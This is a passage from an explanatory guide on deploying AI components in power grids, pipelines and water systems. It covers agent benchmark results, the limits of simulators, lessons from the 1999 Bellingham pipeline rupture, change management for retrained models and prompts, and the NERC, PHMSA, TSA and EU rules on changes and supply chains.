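The length of a test matters too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) stops each test after 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours at the five minutes per step common in these simulations. That is too short to include a second evening peak. A buyer cannot compare survival in such a test with survival over a month.

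### Results for language-model agents

Strong agents rarely fail at self-contained engineering calculations. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of task, such as calculating fault currents, setting relays and scheduling batteries. A program checked each answer by recalculating the physics and did not use the agent's explanation. On new versions of the tasks, the two best agents met every hard constraint in all 41. By the rule of three, 41 tasks without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent, even if all the tasks resembled the buyer's own.

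Cheaper models scored between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, and their results depended heavily on the agent program used with them. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 0.78 with one program and 0.44 with another, so a utility has to test the combination it will install. The errors included a fault current 1,000 times too small, battery schedules that broke the charge limits, and a wrong answer about whether a generator would stay connected through a disturbance. A relay set using that fault current could disconnect a healthy line under ordinary load.

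GPT-5.5 powered one of the two best agents for relay calculations, but it found only 30 per cent of the worst outages when Mylonas and colleagues tested it. Unlike a relay calculation, which has a known method, a search for dangerous outages requires the agent to decide where to look.

Trashchenkov also found a mistake in the test itself. All three agents in the main comparison correctly located a fault in the same section of a network, but the checking program marked them wrong. The checker and the program that produced the reference answers used the same faulty function, so their results had always agreed. A utility can guard against this kind of common-cause failure in its test equipment by working out a few answers by hand.

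Other evaluations use a weak baseline. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses 39 simulated grid failures, tries a repair and checks the result. It compares the agent with a language model that gets only one attempt. This can show whether repeated checking helps, but not whether the agent outperforms the conventional software a control room already has.

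In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents operate seven pumps in a simulated sewer network in eastern China. The existing rules start a pump when the water in a storage tank reaches a set level. The agents also read official weather warnings and can empty the tanks before the rain arrives. If the timing or the water levels do not support the agents' advice, the existing rules continue to control the pumps.

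Over ten real storms, the agents reduced flooding and sewer overflow by 69 to 91 per cent compared with the existing rules. A conventional optimiser reduced them by 79 to 95 per cent, but it had perfect forecasts and measurements from the whole network, which no real utility has. The agents' smallest improvement came in the storm that caused the most flooding under the existing rules. They left 64,000 cubic metres of flooding and overflow in that storm, compared with 34,000 for the optimiser.

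All ten storms came with official warnings, so the test did not show what the agents would do if a warning was missing or false. Tian and colleagues also did not test a fixed rule that starts the pumps when a warning arrives, which might have produced much of the benefit without a language model. Replacing words in the instructions with synonyms changed the results for all four models tested. For the steadiest model, the typical variation was 4.8 per cent of the average. A tester should therefore treat the wording as part of the component and try several versions.

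### What simulators leave out

Critics can object that simulators omit the conditions that cause cascades. In 2003, three Ohio lines touched trees while operating within their ratings, and the alarm program had stalled. In 2025, some Spanish generators disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand. A simulator that assumed official ratings and equipment that worked as specified would have included none of these failures.

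Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge several such gaps in their simulator, which uses synthetic data, models breakdowns as random events without testing the loss of every component, and handles overloaded lines differently from real operators. Thapa and colleagues find a similar mismatch across research on AI security, which often assumes controlled tests on offline systems. Operators have to keep the plant running, work with incomplete measurements and fit tests into short windows.

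One reply is that testers can simulate a failure without knowing what would cause it. No calculation of overloads would have predicted the loss of the first Ohio line, which failed at 44 per cent of its emergency rating, but an N-1 test would have included it anyway. Testers can also make generators disconnect a few kilovolts too early, freeze the alarm screen or falsify a meter reading, as in the experiments with disturbed inputs described earlier.

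Engineers can also test the simulator by loading data from the hour before a past disturbance and checking whether the simulated network behaves as the real one did. If the simulated voltage stays stable where the real voltage became unstable, the simulator is a poor test of an AI voltage controller. Running the AI alongside the live system then exposes it to bad sensor readings and missing data, which a simulator may lack.

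These replies answer much of the objection, but they cannot cover a condition nobody has thought of. Three thousand trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only for situations like those tested. Passing in simulation therefore justifies only moving to the next stage, though a failure there is a good reason to stop. The AI can also be set to hand control back to operators when conditions fall outside the range tested.

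## Managing changes to an AI component

On 10 June 1999 a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, about half an hour after a computer administrator added two records to a database. The database was part of the live SCADA system that Olympic Pipe Line Company used to run the pipeline. About 237,000 gallons of petrol (900 cubic metres) escaped, ran into a creek and caught fire an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died. The accident also damaged the city's water treatment plant, and workers had to build temporary facilities to keep about 30,000 customers supplied.

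*Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes the sequence. The new records were to hold pump vibration data, which a utility today might collect to train a model that predicts pump failures. At about 15:10 the SCADA system began to log errors. The administrator checked the records, found nothing wrong and left the room without telling the controllers. A few minutes later a controller switched the flow to a different customer, which always raised the pressure. Controllers usually responded by starting a second pump at an unattended station downstream, but at 15:18:58 the system failed to carry out that command.

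The main computer automatically copied its database, including the new records, to the backup computer, so the backup did not help. At about 15:28 a valve closed by itself, the pressure behind it rose from 15 to 103 bar in about a minute, and the pipe burst. A supervisor then deleted the records and the system recovered, but nobody in the control room knew about the rupture. The company restarted the pipeline, and about a third of the spilled petrol escaped after the restart.

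The NTSB concluded that the controller could probably have prevented the pressure rise if the SCADA system had kept responding. It called the database work the likely reason for the slowdown, though testers could not reproduce the slowdown by entering faulty records again. The database work was only one of five causes. An excavator had gouged the pipe years earlier, and the company had misjudged inspection results, not properly tested its safety devices, and not dealt with a valve that had closed unexpectedly 41 times in six months.

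Change management is the procedure for proposing, assessing, testing, approving, recording and, if necessary, reversing a change. At Olympic, it would have meant testing the records on a separate computer first, warning the controllers, and keeping a backup without the change. The investigators recommended testing on a separate computer. They also found that everyone who worked on the system shared one login with full privileges, so no one could tell from the logs who had done what.

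An AI component can change in more ways than a database can. Engineers may retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, a vendor may replace it, and the plant around it may change while the software stays the same. The law covers some of these changes more fully than others.

### What the power rules require

NERC's standard CIP-010 governs changes to the control systems of the bulk power system. The version in force, CIP-010-4, uses a baseline configuration, which is the recorded and approved state of each system. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) lists five items the baseline must contain: the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source applications, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. A change to any of these requires authorisation. The baseline does not have to include device drivers or small programs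 that come with the operating system.

Its successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, drops the baseline. Utilities increasingly run several virtual computers on one physical machine, and programs may move between machines or start only when needed, so a list of what is installed on each computer quickly goes out of date. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) argues that the real goal was to authorise changes, and that updating the list within 30 days of a change was never a security goal in itself.

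| | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that need authorisation | Any change to the five baseline items | Changes that alter how a technical security control behaves |
| Record | Baseline updated within 30 days | Evidence of authorisation; a baseline is optional |
| Testing before installation (high-impact systems) | Check that security controls still work | The same, except in certain emergencies |
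| Software from outside | Verify who supplied it and that nobody altered it, if the supplier provides a way | The same |
| Monitoring every 35 days (high-impact systems) | Changes to the baseline | Unauthorised changes in seven categories, such as open ports, software and user accounts |

These security controls are the ones utilities use to meet two other standards, CIP-005 on network boundaries and CIP-007 on such things as passwords, malware and logs. The new standard therefore covers some things that the old baseline missed, including the settings that keep virtual computers separate. It sets no deadline for authorising a change, so a utility can make an urgent repair and approve it afterwards.

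CIP-007 also requires a utility to look for new security patches at least every 35 days, according to *Security Patch Management* (2026) from Texas RE, one of NERC's regional bodies. The utility then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. It could therefore take about 70 days to act on a patch released the day after a review and still comply. Texas RE notes that a designated senior manager, or a delegate, can extend the time allowed for a plan. These deadlines don't apply to an update that only makes a model more accurate, because that is not a security patch.

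### Order 919 and its dates

FERC approved CIP-010-5, a revised CIP-007 and nine other standards on 19 March 2026 in Order 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The order took effect on 26 May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, gives the same mandatory date in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

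Utilities may switch to the new version of CIP-010 six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, and the first of those dates was 26 November 2026. Neighbouring utilities may therefore work under different versions until July 2028, so a vendor that advertises compliance with CIP-010 should say which version it means.

In several of the new standards, the phrase "per system capability" excuses a utility from a requirement that its equipment cannot meet. Utilities needed approval for such exceptions under the old process, but NERC wanted them to decide for themselves, and gave the example of a "black box" device with few settings. A sealed AI appliance that cannot report changes to its own software might qualify for the same exception under the monitoring rule.

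FERC agreed to end advance approval but objected to the lack of oversight. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, collect a report on each exception and publish totals to the Commission every year. NERC and MISO expected no increase in use of the exception, while the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, argued that some new technologies would need it. The annual totals should show whether use increases, but the first are not due until 12 months after the standards become mandatory.

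In both versions of CIP-010, the required test shows only whether a change has weakened the security controls. A retrained model that leaves every password, port and log unchanged could pass that test and still send dangerous set-points.

### Who the power rules leave out

NERC sorts control systems by the harm they could do to the bulk power system. The high-impact tier consists of major control centres. The medium tier includes power stations of 1,500 MW or more, the most important substations and smaller control centres. Everything else on the bulk power system is low-impact. CIP-010-5, like earlier versions, does not apply to a utility whose systems are all low-impact.

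This leaves out most of the OT that runs the grid, which lies outside the medium and high tiers according to NERC's CIP roadmap of January 2026. It also leaves out most local distribution networks, because they are outside the bulk power system.

One cloud service controls the three 400 MW battery plants described earlier. Each plant is far below the 1,500 MW threshold, and even their combined capacity is below it, so they would normally be low-impact. CIP-010 would not require their owners to test or authorise a new version of the controller, although a bad version could remove 1,200 MW at once. A threshold for each site works reasonably well when sites fail independently, but sites that share a model can fail together.

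The standards mainly cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the bulk power system within 15 minutes, so a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand may fall outside them, even in a high-impact control centre. In the earlier example of the city with three power lines, a forecast that was 60 MW too low left the city exposed to a blackout, but not until the following day.

A separate standard, CIP-003, sets some security requirements for low-impact systems. A stronger version, CIP-003-11, applies from 1 July 2029, according to ReliabilityFirst. It focuses on remote access and malicious traffic and adds no general procedure for managing changes.

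### Pipelines

PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, wrote its control-room rules ten years after the Bellingham pipeline explosion. 49 CFR 192.631 covers gas, and 49 CFR 195.446 covers oil, petrol and other hazardous liquids. Both apply to companies whose controllers operate pipelines through SCADA, but small gas distributors and gas transmission companies without compressor stations must follow only part of the gas rule.

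Three of the duties matter most for changes:

- When a company adds or moves field equipment, or makes another change to equipment or SCADA displays that affects safety, it must check that each display matches the real device.
- It must test any backup SCADA system at least once each calendar year.
- It must involve the control room in planning physical changes to the pipeline. The gas rule adds significant changes to its hydraulics or configuration.

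These rules would probably have improved communication at Olympic but might not have prevented the failure. The change there was to database records, not to field equipment or a display. The backup computer could have passed an annual test, because it worked until it received the same records. Neither rule requires a company to test SCADA software changes on a separate computer first.

These rules do not clearly cover every update to an AI optimiser. If a new version would run a gas compressor station at much higher pressures, the company could reasonably treat that as a significant hydraulic change and involve the controllers. But if it makes many small changes to set-points, the company might conclude that the rule does not apply.

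Since the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has relied on temporary directives to govern pipeline security at the companies it considers critical. These companies must have a TSA-approved security plan, divide their networks, control access, watch for intruders and install patches according to risk. If a patch would severely disrupt operations, the company must describe other protections and a timetable for them.

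TSA's directives expire unless the agency renews them, and their wording has changed over time, so a company has to check which version is in force. It also has to check the status of the permanent rule that TSA proposed in November 2024 for pipelines, railways and some bus companies. Like the CIP standards, the directives concern attacks. They do not require anyone to show that a retrained model still chooses safe pressures.

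### Water

Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computers and automated equipment, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have completed the assessment, and review both the assessment and the plan at least every five years. Wastewater systems and smaller water systems are exempt.

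The latest deadlines for the assessments ran from March 2025 for the largest systems to June 2026 for the smallest. If a small waterworks certified its assessment in June 2026 and connected a dosing model in August, its next assessment would not be due until 2031. By then it might have retrained the model dozens of times. Unlike CIP-010, Section 1433 does not require a utility to test, approve or record such changes.

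In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

The federal lead and copper rule requires state approval for certain long-term treatment changes, such as a switch to another coagulant, because they can make pipes corrode. The rule does not count a dosing model's adjustments as long-term changes, since they follow the daily condition of the raw water. States may have stricter rules, so a utility should ask its state regulator before it gives a model control of treatment.

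### The European Union's AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property.

The second half of the definition could cover many components that perform no safety function. For example, an optimiser that saves fuel at a compressor station could raise the pressure dangerously if it failed. The Act's introductory text suggests a narrower meaning. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed to run the infrastructure, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. It also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A company with such an optimiser could argue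 for either reading and should record which one it chose and why.

The provider of a high-risk system (usually the vendor) must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. For utility systems, the provider can do this without an outside body. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

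A utility takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. It also takes them on if it gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, so an engineer could turn the utility into a provider without writing any software.

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Systems in service before the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. A utility could lose this exemption by upgrading a system, so it needs to know in advance which changes would count as significant.

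### Four changes to an AI component

Applying these rules to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or prompts (the written instructions a language model follows) takes interpretation, because NERC and PHMSA did not write the rules with either in mind. An auditor may disagree with that interpretation. The table is for a high-impact system on the grid, a pipeline under the full control-room rules and a high-risk system in the EU. It leaves out section 1433, which would cover any of the four changes only at the next five-year review.

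| Change | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 | US pipeline control-room rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Yes, if they arrive as new software; otherwise unclear | Only if a security control behaves differently | Only if displays, equipment or hydraulics change significantly | Yes, if unplanned and compliance or purpose changes |
| New prompt | Probably not | Only if a security control behaves differently | Probably not | Yes, on the same test |
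| Vendor's silent update of a hosted model | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, on the same test, but the duty falls on the provider |
| Model that learns while running | Unclear | One approval might cover the whole process | Only if the effects become significant | No, if the provider set the limits of learning in advance |

If a vendor delivers retrained weights in a new version of its program, the version number in the baseline changes and CIP-010-4 applies. If an engineer replaces only the weights file, the standard applies only if the utility counts that file as custom software. NERC says that software a utility installs intentionally could be custom software if it is neither commercial nor open-source, so a cautious utility would count the file.

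The case for including retraining is weaker under CIP-010-5. NERC excludes routine antivirus signature updates because they do not change how the protection is configured, and new weights for a dispatch model have even less to do with security controls. Retraining an AI tool that the utility uses to detect intruders would be an exception, since it could change what the tool reports.

Retraining can greatly affect the physical process. In the gas-network simulation described earlier, refitting the whole model made pressure violations far more common. Neither version of CIP-010 would require a test that could detect this increase.

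Suppose a control room uses a language-model assistant to search its manuals. An engineer adds one sentence to the prompt, telling the assistant to recommend which line to disconnect when another is overloaded. No software, port or patch has changed, so CIP-010-4 probably does not apply. If the engineer also gave the assistant access to live grid data, the change to the access settings would need authorisation, but the added sentence still might not.

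The AI Act deals with this case better because it classifies systems partly by what they are for. The assistant has gone from finding documents to advising on switching. If bad advice could endanger people, the new purpose might make the assistant high-risk and the utility its provider.

When a model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can replace it without changing anything at the utility. CIP-010 requires a utility to check outside software before installing it, but here the utility installs nothing. The standard's 35-day monitoring would detect no change in the utility's own systems. In the Order 919 proceeding, GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud services explicitly, but FERC ruled that this was out of scope.

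Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system would have to assess a substantial update. But the provider may rent the underlying model from another company and learn late that it has changed. Contracts can require notice of such changes. The utility can also look for changes by asking the model the same questions every night and checking the answers against known facts, such as the limit on each power line. Comparing the wording of the answers would be unreliable, because it may vary even when the model has not changed.

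If an update changes the answer to one question in 20, a nightly check of 50 varied questions has about a 92 per cent chance of detecting the change, compared with 64 per cent for a check of 20. If the update changes only one answer in 1,000, even the 50-question check has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. The check is therefore a reasonable way to detect widespread changes, but a poor substitute for notice from the vendor.

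Nobody can approve every version of a controller that learns while running and updates itself every five minutes. But NERC's examples of evidence for CIP-010-5 include a record that authorises a system to make changes automatically, so one approval might cover the learning process. Similarly, the AI Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in advance and described them in its first assessment.

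Both approaches depend on how tightly the permitted changes are defined. Suppose a waterworks lets its dosing model keep learning as long as each day's version sets doses within 0.1 milligrams per litre of the previous day's. After 60 days the doses could be wrong by 6 milligrams per litre, even though every version passed its daily check. The check should compare each version with the last one that engineers tested, and stop the learning when the difference reaches a limit.

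A simpler arrangement is to let a copy of the model learn while the version that controls the pump stays fixed. Once a month, engineers test the copy and decide whether to install it. This turns the fourth case into the first, with 12 changes a year to review instead of about 105,000. The plant adapts more slowly, which would matter only if conditions changed faster than engineers could test. Few treatment plants need a model that learns within minutes, because a fixed model can still respond to new readings that quickly.

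### A usable change record

Since the rules leave these gaps, a utility needs its own procedure for AI changes, and it can use the same one whether or not a standard covers the system. The utility first has to decide which events should start the procedure. A list limited to software changes would miss plant changes that cause model drift, such as a new brand of coagulant.

| Trigger | Minimum test | Approver | Way back |
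|---|---|---|---|
| New weights or model version | Repeat the earlier tests, with difficult days reported separately | Process engineer who did not build the model | Previous version, if it still suits the plant |
| New prompt or reference document | Fixed questions, including ones the model should refuse | Control-room supervisor | Previous text, kept with the model version it was tested on |
| Hosted model gives different answers | The same questions, plus any task that operators rely on | Control-room supervisor | Suspend the assistant and use the manuals |
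| New sensor, pump or chemical | Compare the model with fresh measurements | Process engineer | Fixed rules that engineers have updated for the new equipment |
| Wider limits or more authority | New hazard analysis and a test of the separate protections | Safety engineer and operations manager | Previous limits |

The amount of work should depend on what triggered the change procedure. If correcting a spelling mistake in a manual required a full set of tests, staff would soon bypass the procedure. A utility can approve a class of minor changes in advance, as long as the class is narrow and someone checks a sample of the results. In an emergency, operators should be able to act first and complete the record afterwards, as CIP-010-5 allows, and they should never need permission to switch the AI off.

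The next table shows a completed record for the river waterworks. The plant is changing its coagulant, so its dosing model needs retraining.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | New coagulant arrives on 1 March |
| What changes | Model version 7 replaces version 6; the dose table in the PLC also gets new values |
| What stays the same | PLC limits: 10 to 40 milligrams per litre, and no more than 1 milligram per litre every five minutes |
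| Who else is affected | Laboratory, night shift, and a second plant that uses the same model |
| Process tests | Compare version 7 with laboratory doses for clear, cloudy and very cloudy water; its error must be no larger than the new table's in any group |
| Security tests | Confirm the source of the file and that nobody altered it; check for new accounts or open ports |
| Failure tests | On the test PLC, request 45 milligrams per litre, then disconnect the model; the PLC must refuse the dose and switch to the table |
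| Approval | Process engineer, with the shift supervisor's agreement on the time |
| Installation | Dry weekday morning with the town's tank full; version 7 does not go to the backup server yet |
| Stop if | Two laboratory tests in a row differ from the model by more than 2 milligrams per litre |
| Way back | Updated dose table in the PLC |
| Close the record | After the first storm, once the engineer has reviewed the results |

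Past readings are of little use for testing version 7 because they show how the river water responded to the old coagulant. The laboratory has to dose fresh samples with the new product. To test very cloudy water, it may have to add sediment to a sample or wait for rain.

Reinstalling version 6 would be a mistake here because it learned from the old coagulant and could choose wrong doses for the new one. The dose table is a safer fallback, but only if engineers have also updated it for the new coagulant, so it belongs in the same change record as the model. In other cases, the old version is a sound choice if the utility has kept everything it needs to run. The model's weights alone may not work with a newer software library or a meter that reports in different units.

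The backup server keeps version 6 for a while so that the change doesn't reach both computers at once, as one did at Olympic. If the main server fails during that time, the PLC should use the dose table instead of accepting doses from version 6. Once version 7 has run well, engineers can install it on the backup too.

Operators also need to be able to return to the previous method quickly enough. At Bellingham, about 38 minutes passed between the first error messages and a stable SCADA system, while the final pressure rise took about a minute. At the waterworks, taking ten minutes to return to the dose table would probably be acceptable, because treatment takes hours. The engineer should measure how long the return takes during the failure test and write it in the record.

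## Buying AI: supply-chain rules and contract terms

A utility that buys an AI product usually signs one contract but depends on several companies. Suppose a grid control room subscribes to a language-model assistant that searches its manuals. The vendor may have written only the model's instructions and the user interface, while a second company trained the general-purpose base model and a third owns the computers that run it. Any of the three can change how the assistant answers.

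### What comes with an AI product

The table refers to a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components from which a piece of software is built.

| Part | Who can usually change it | Would the utility know? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Base-model company, vendor, data suppliers | Rarely |
| Base model | The company that trained it | Only if the vendor passes on the news |
| Adaptation to utility work | Vendor, sometimes the utility's own engineers | For its own changes, yes; otherwise from release notes |
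| Software libraries | The people who maintain them; the vendor decides when to adopt a new version | From an up-to-date SBOM |
| Hosting | Cloud provider, vendor | Often only when the service slows or stops |
| Updates | Vendor | Yes, if the utility installs them itself |
| Remote support | Vendor's staff and contractors | Yes, if the utility logs their connections |

Some AI products have fewer outside dependencies. A dosing model trained only on one plant's records has no base model, and if it runs on a server at the plant, it needs no cloud provider. CISA and its partners describe three ways to obtain AI: buy a finished product, have a vendor adapt one, or build it. Building gives a utility the most control over the design, but its engineers would still use outside libraries and would have to maintain the system.

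Utilities can also buy AI without meaning to. The agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. A waterworks that replaces a broken pump controller could acquire a model that predicts wear and sends readings to the manufacturer. Buyers should ask about AI in every device they order.

### Supply-chain rules for the power grid

NERC's standard CIP-013 governs purchasing for high- and medium-impact control systems. The version in force, CIP-013-2, requires a utility to have a plan for assessing the security risks of what it buys. The plan must cover six matters:

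- notice of security incidents at the vendor;
- a coordinated response to them;
- notice when a vendor's employee should lose access;
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities;
- checks that software is genuine and unaltered;
- control of the vendor's remote access.

The standard does not require the utility to obtain these terms. NERC's requirement does not cover the wording of the contract or whether the vendor follows it. A utility can ask a vendor for notice of vulnerabilities, accept a refusal, record the risk and still comply.

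All six matters concern security, so if a model recommends disconnecting the wrong power line because it was trained on poor data, the vendor may have no incident or vulnerability to disclose.

In Order 912 of 18 September 2025, FERC (2025) found that utilities could install equipment on the strength of an outdated risk assessment. It directed NERC to write rules that:

1. set a maximum time between the first assessment and installation, after which the utility must assess the product again;
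2. make utilities reassess vendors, products and services periodically during a contract;
3. make them document, track and respond to every supply-chain risk they identify;
4. extend the protections to "protected cyber assets", which are lesser devices on the same protected network as a control system.

A server that runs an advisory AI tool inside that network could fall into the last group.

FERC had also proposed that utilities check whether vendors' answers were complete and accurate. It dropped this proposal after a workshop in March 2025 and now only encourages such checks. Workshop participants did not dispute that unchecked answers were a security risk, but they said auditors would have no clear test of compliance, outside audits were costly, and utilities had little leverage over vendors. FERC also declined to cover low-impact systems, restrict vendors by country, or make utilities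 renegotiate existing contracts.

The missing check on vendors' claims matters more for AI than for a network switch. A vendor may state that its forecasting model was trained on ten years of storms, and the buyer usually cannot confirm this. The buyer can still test the model on local storms, which is better evidence of how it will perform than its training history.

NERC has 18 months to submit the new rules. In Order 912, this period starts on the date of issue in two passages and on the effective date, 24 November 2025, in a third. FERC's public summary uses the effective date. Johnson's *2025-06 Project Update* (2026), a NERC presentation, gives a deadline of 21 May 2027.

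Johnson also describes a draft of the next standard, CIP-013-4. It would require a new assessment if more than 24 months passed before a product was installed in a high-impact system, or 36 months for a medium-impact one. After installation, utilities would reassess "periodically", with no fixed interval. NERC planned a first ballot for 26 May to 9 July 2026, and Texas RE (2026) lists eight drafting-team meetings in August, so the text may have changed. The standard would take effect on the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 18 months after FERC approves it. For example, if FERC approved it in March 2028, utilities would have to comply from 1 October 2029.

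A vendor that releases a new version of its AI product every month would release 24 in the two years before a high-impact utility had to do another assessment. Amazon Web Services told FERC that events such as a change in a supplier's ownership should trigger reassessment. A utility can already add similar triggers to its own plan, such as a new base model, host or owner.

### Vendor access at smaller sites

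CIP-013 does not apply to low-impact sites, but CIP-003 covers vendors' connections to them. Since 1 April 2026, version CIP-003-9 has required owners who allow such connections to be able to identify a vendor's remote access, disable it and detect malicious traffic on it.

The commands that one cloud service sends to the three 400 MW battery plants described earlier would probably count as vendor access. Each owner would then need a way to cut the service off, but the standard does not specify what the battery should do next. A plant that kept following its last command might discharge until it was empty, so the owner should settle how the plant will respond to a cutoff before signing the contract.

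CIP-003-11, which applies from July 2029, goes further. According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), owners will have to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit, and look for malicious communications in all outside traffic, whether or not it comes from a vendor. FERC estimates that this will cost each of 406 small companies about $34,000.

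In a comment on the proposal, Tammer Haddad objected that the standard requires companies to detect intruders but not to act against them. FERC replied that low-impact sites must already have incident response plans, and left further work to NERC's guidance. The objection is serious where AI runs the plant, because an alert at night achieves little if the operator on duty is not allowed to disconnect the service without calling the vendor.

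### The executive order on foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment in the bulk power system. The order lets the Department of Energy (DOE) block purchases, imports and installations that involve suppliers connected to certain countries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026). It covers countries under US arms embargoes or related sanctions, plus any that DOE adds. Of the countries already covered, only China is generally considered a major supplier of grid equipment.

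The order covers generation, batteries, inverters, industrial controls and transmission equipment at 69 kilovolts and above, but not local distribution. It also covers associated software, digital services and remote access. DOE may also require owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they installed before the order, though it must first consider reliability, safety and the supply of secure replacements. DOE has 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to issue its rules.

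Suppose an American vendor builds a battery controller on a Chinese base model that anyone can download, and runs the model in an American data centre. The order might cover the model as critical software, or DOE might decide that a downloaded file gives its developer no access to the grid. Morgan Lewis lists the treatment of components and services among the open issues. Until DOE settles the question, a buyer can ask where each model comes from and agree in the contract who pays if the vendor has to replace one.

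### AI in the cloud

Under the CIP standards, a utility identifies its devices, draws a boundary around their network and controls who crosses it. A cloud service has no fixed device to identify. The provider may move a model between machines within minutes and may run other customers' programs beside it. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, argues that standards based on devices cannot apply to such services. Folkerth is on the NERC team drafting cloud rules but was giving a personal view.

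A utility would also struggle to prove that it complied. For example, the CIP standards require background checks on people with access to the more important control systems. A utility can show an auditor the records for its own staff, but it may not be able to obtain those records for technicians at a cloud provider's data centres.

Whether a utility can run AI in the cloud depends on what the AI does. The commentator Alrich explains in *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* that utilities may now keep protected information about their control systems there, so an assistant that searches such documents could run there too. But larger utilities cannot put systems that monitor or operate the grid in the cloud without risking many violations, Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*.

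Low-impact sites have fewer requirements, so cloud-based AI is easier to use at small plants than in large control centres. Some generating companies already run cloud-based control centres and are growing past the 1,500 MW threshold for medium impact, according to Folkerth. If one company owned the three battery plants and added a fourth of the same size, its control centre would manage 1,600 MW, and it might have to move the same controller out of the cloud.

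NERC proposes a second set of standards, the 100-series, alongside the current ones. The new set would apply to any system with a cloud component, and utilities could choose either set for other systems. The new standards would state objectives, such as limiting access to people who need it, and each utility would write a security plan explaining how it met them. One standard would cover problems specific to the cloud.

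This would make hosted AI easier to use, but suppliers would still hold much of the evidence of compliance. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) advises utilities to consider contract terms on audits, logs, subcontractors and notice of changes, because a utility may otherwise be unable to show that it met an objective. Like the present standards, the objectives cover security, not the quality of a model's set-points.

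The 100-series standards impose no duties yet, because NERC had adopted none of them by August 2026. NERC invited informal comments on drafts of CIP-102, CIP-103, CIP-105 and CIP-113 from 8 July to 21 August 2026, according to *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) by HSI, a compliance software vendor. In August, HSI expected a formal ballot later in the year.

Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing the project, and FERC would then have to approve the result. Alrich, in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, thinks utilities are unlikely to be using the standards before 2030. The drafts rely on the terms "cyber service" and "system" without defining either, and Alrich considers this omission serious enough to prevent approval. A utility that signs a five-year contract for hosted AI today should therefore expect the existing rules to apply for most of its term.

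### Pipelines and water in the United States

No comparable federal purchasing standard is mandatory for American pipelines or water systems. TSA's pipeline directives do not specify how a company should choose a product. TSA's proposed permanent rule would add supply-chain duties, including contract terms that require vendors to report security incidents and vulnerabilities.

Water systems have even less guidance. A utility that must carry out section 1433 assessments should consider an AI product in its next one, but that may be up to five years after the purchase. Public utilities must also follow state and local procurement law, which often favours the lowest acceptable bid. A utility that wants a feature such as an off switch therefore needs to require it in the tender, because it may have to pay extra or go without if it asks later.

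### European rules on suppliers

The EU's NIS2 directive makes utilities responsible for managing risk from their suppliers. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. The directive covers electricity, gas, oil, drinking water and waste water, but most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt. A covered utility must consider each direct supplier's weaknesses, product quality and security practices. The company that trained a base model is often an indirect supplier, so the utility has to ask the vendor about that company.

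Under NIS2, a utility must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If a vendor waits a week to disclose that its product has been compromised, the utility is not in breach, because the 24 hours start only when the utility learns of it. But other customers may run the same compromised product all week.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on the manufacturer. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including any cloud service that the product needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. An AI assistant that staff open in a web browser would generally fall outside it.

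| Date | What applies under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
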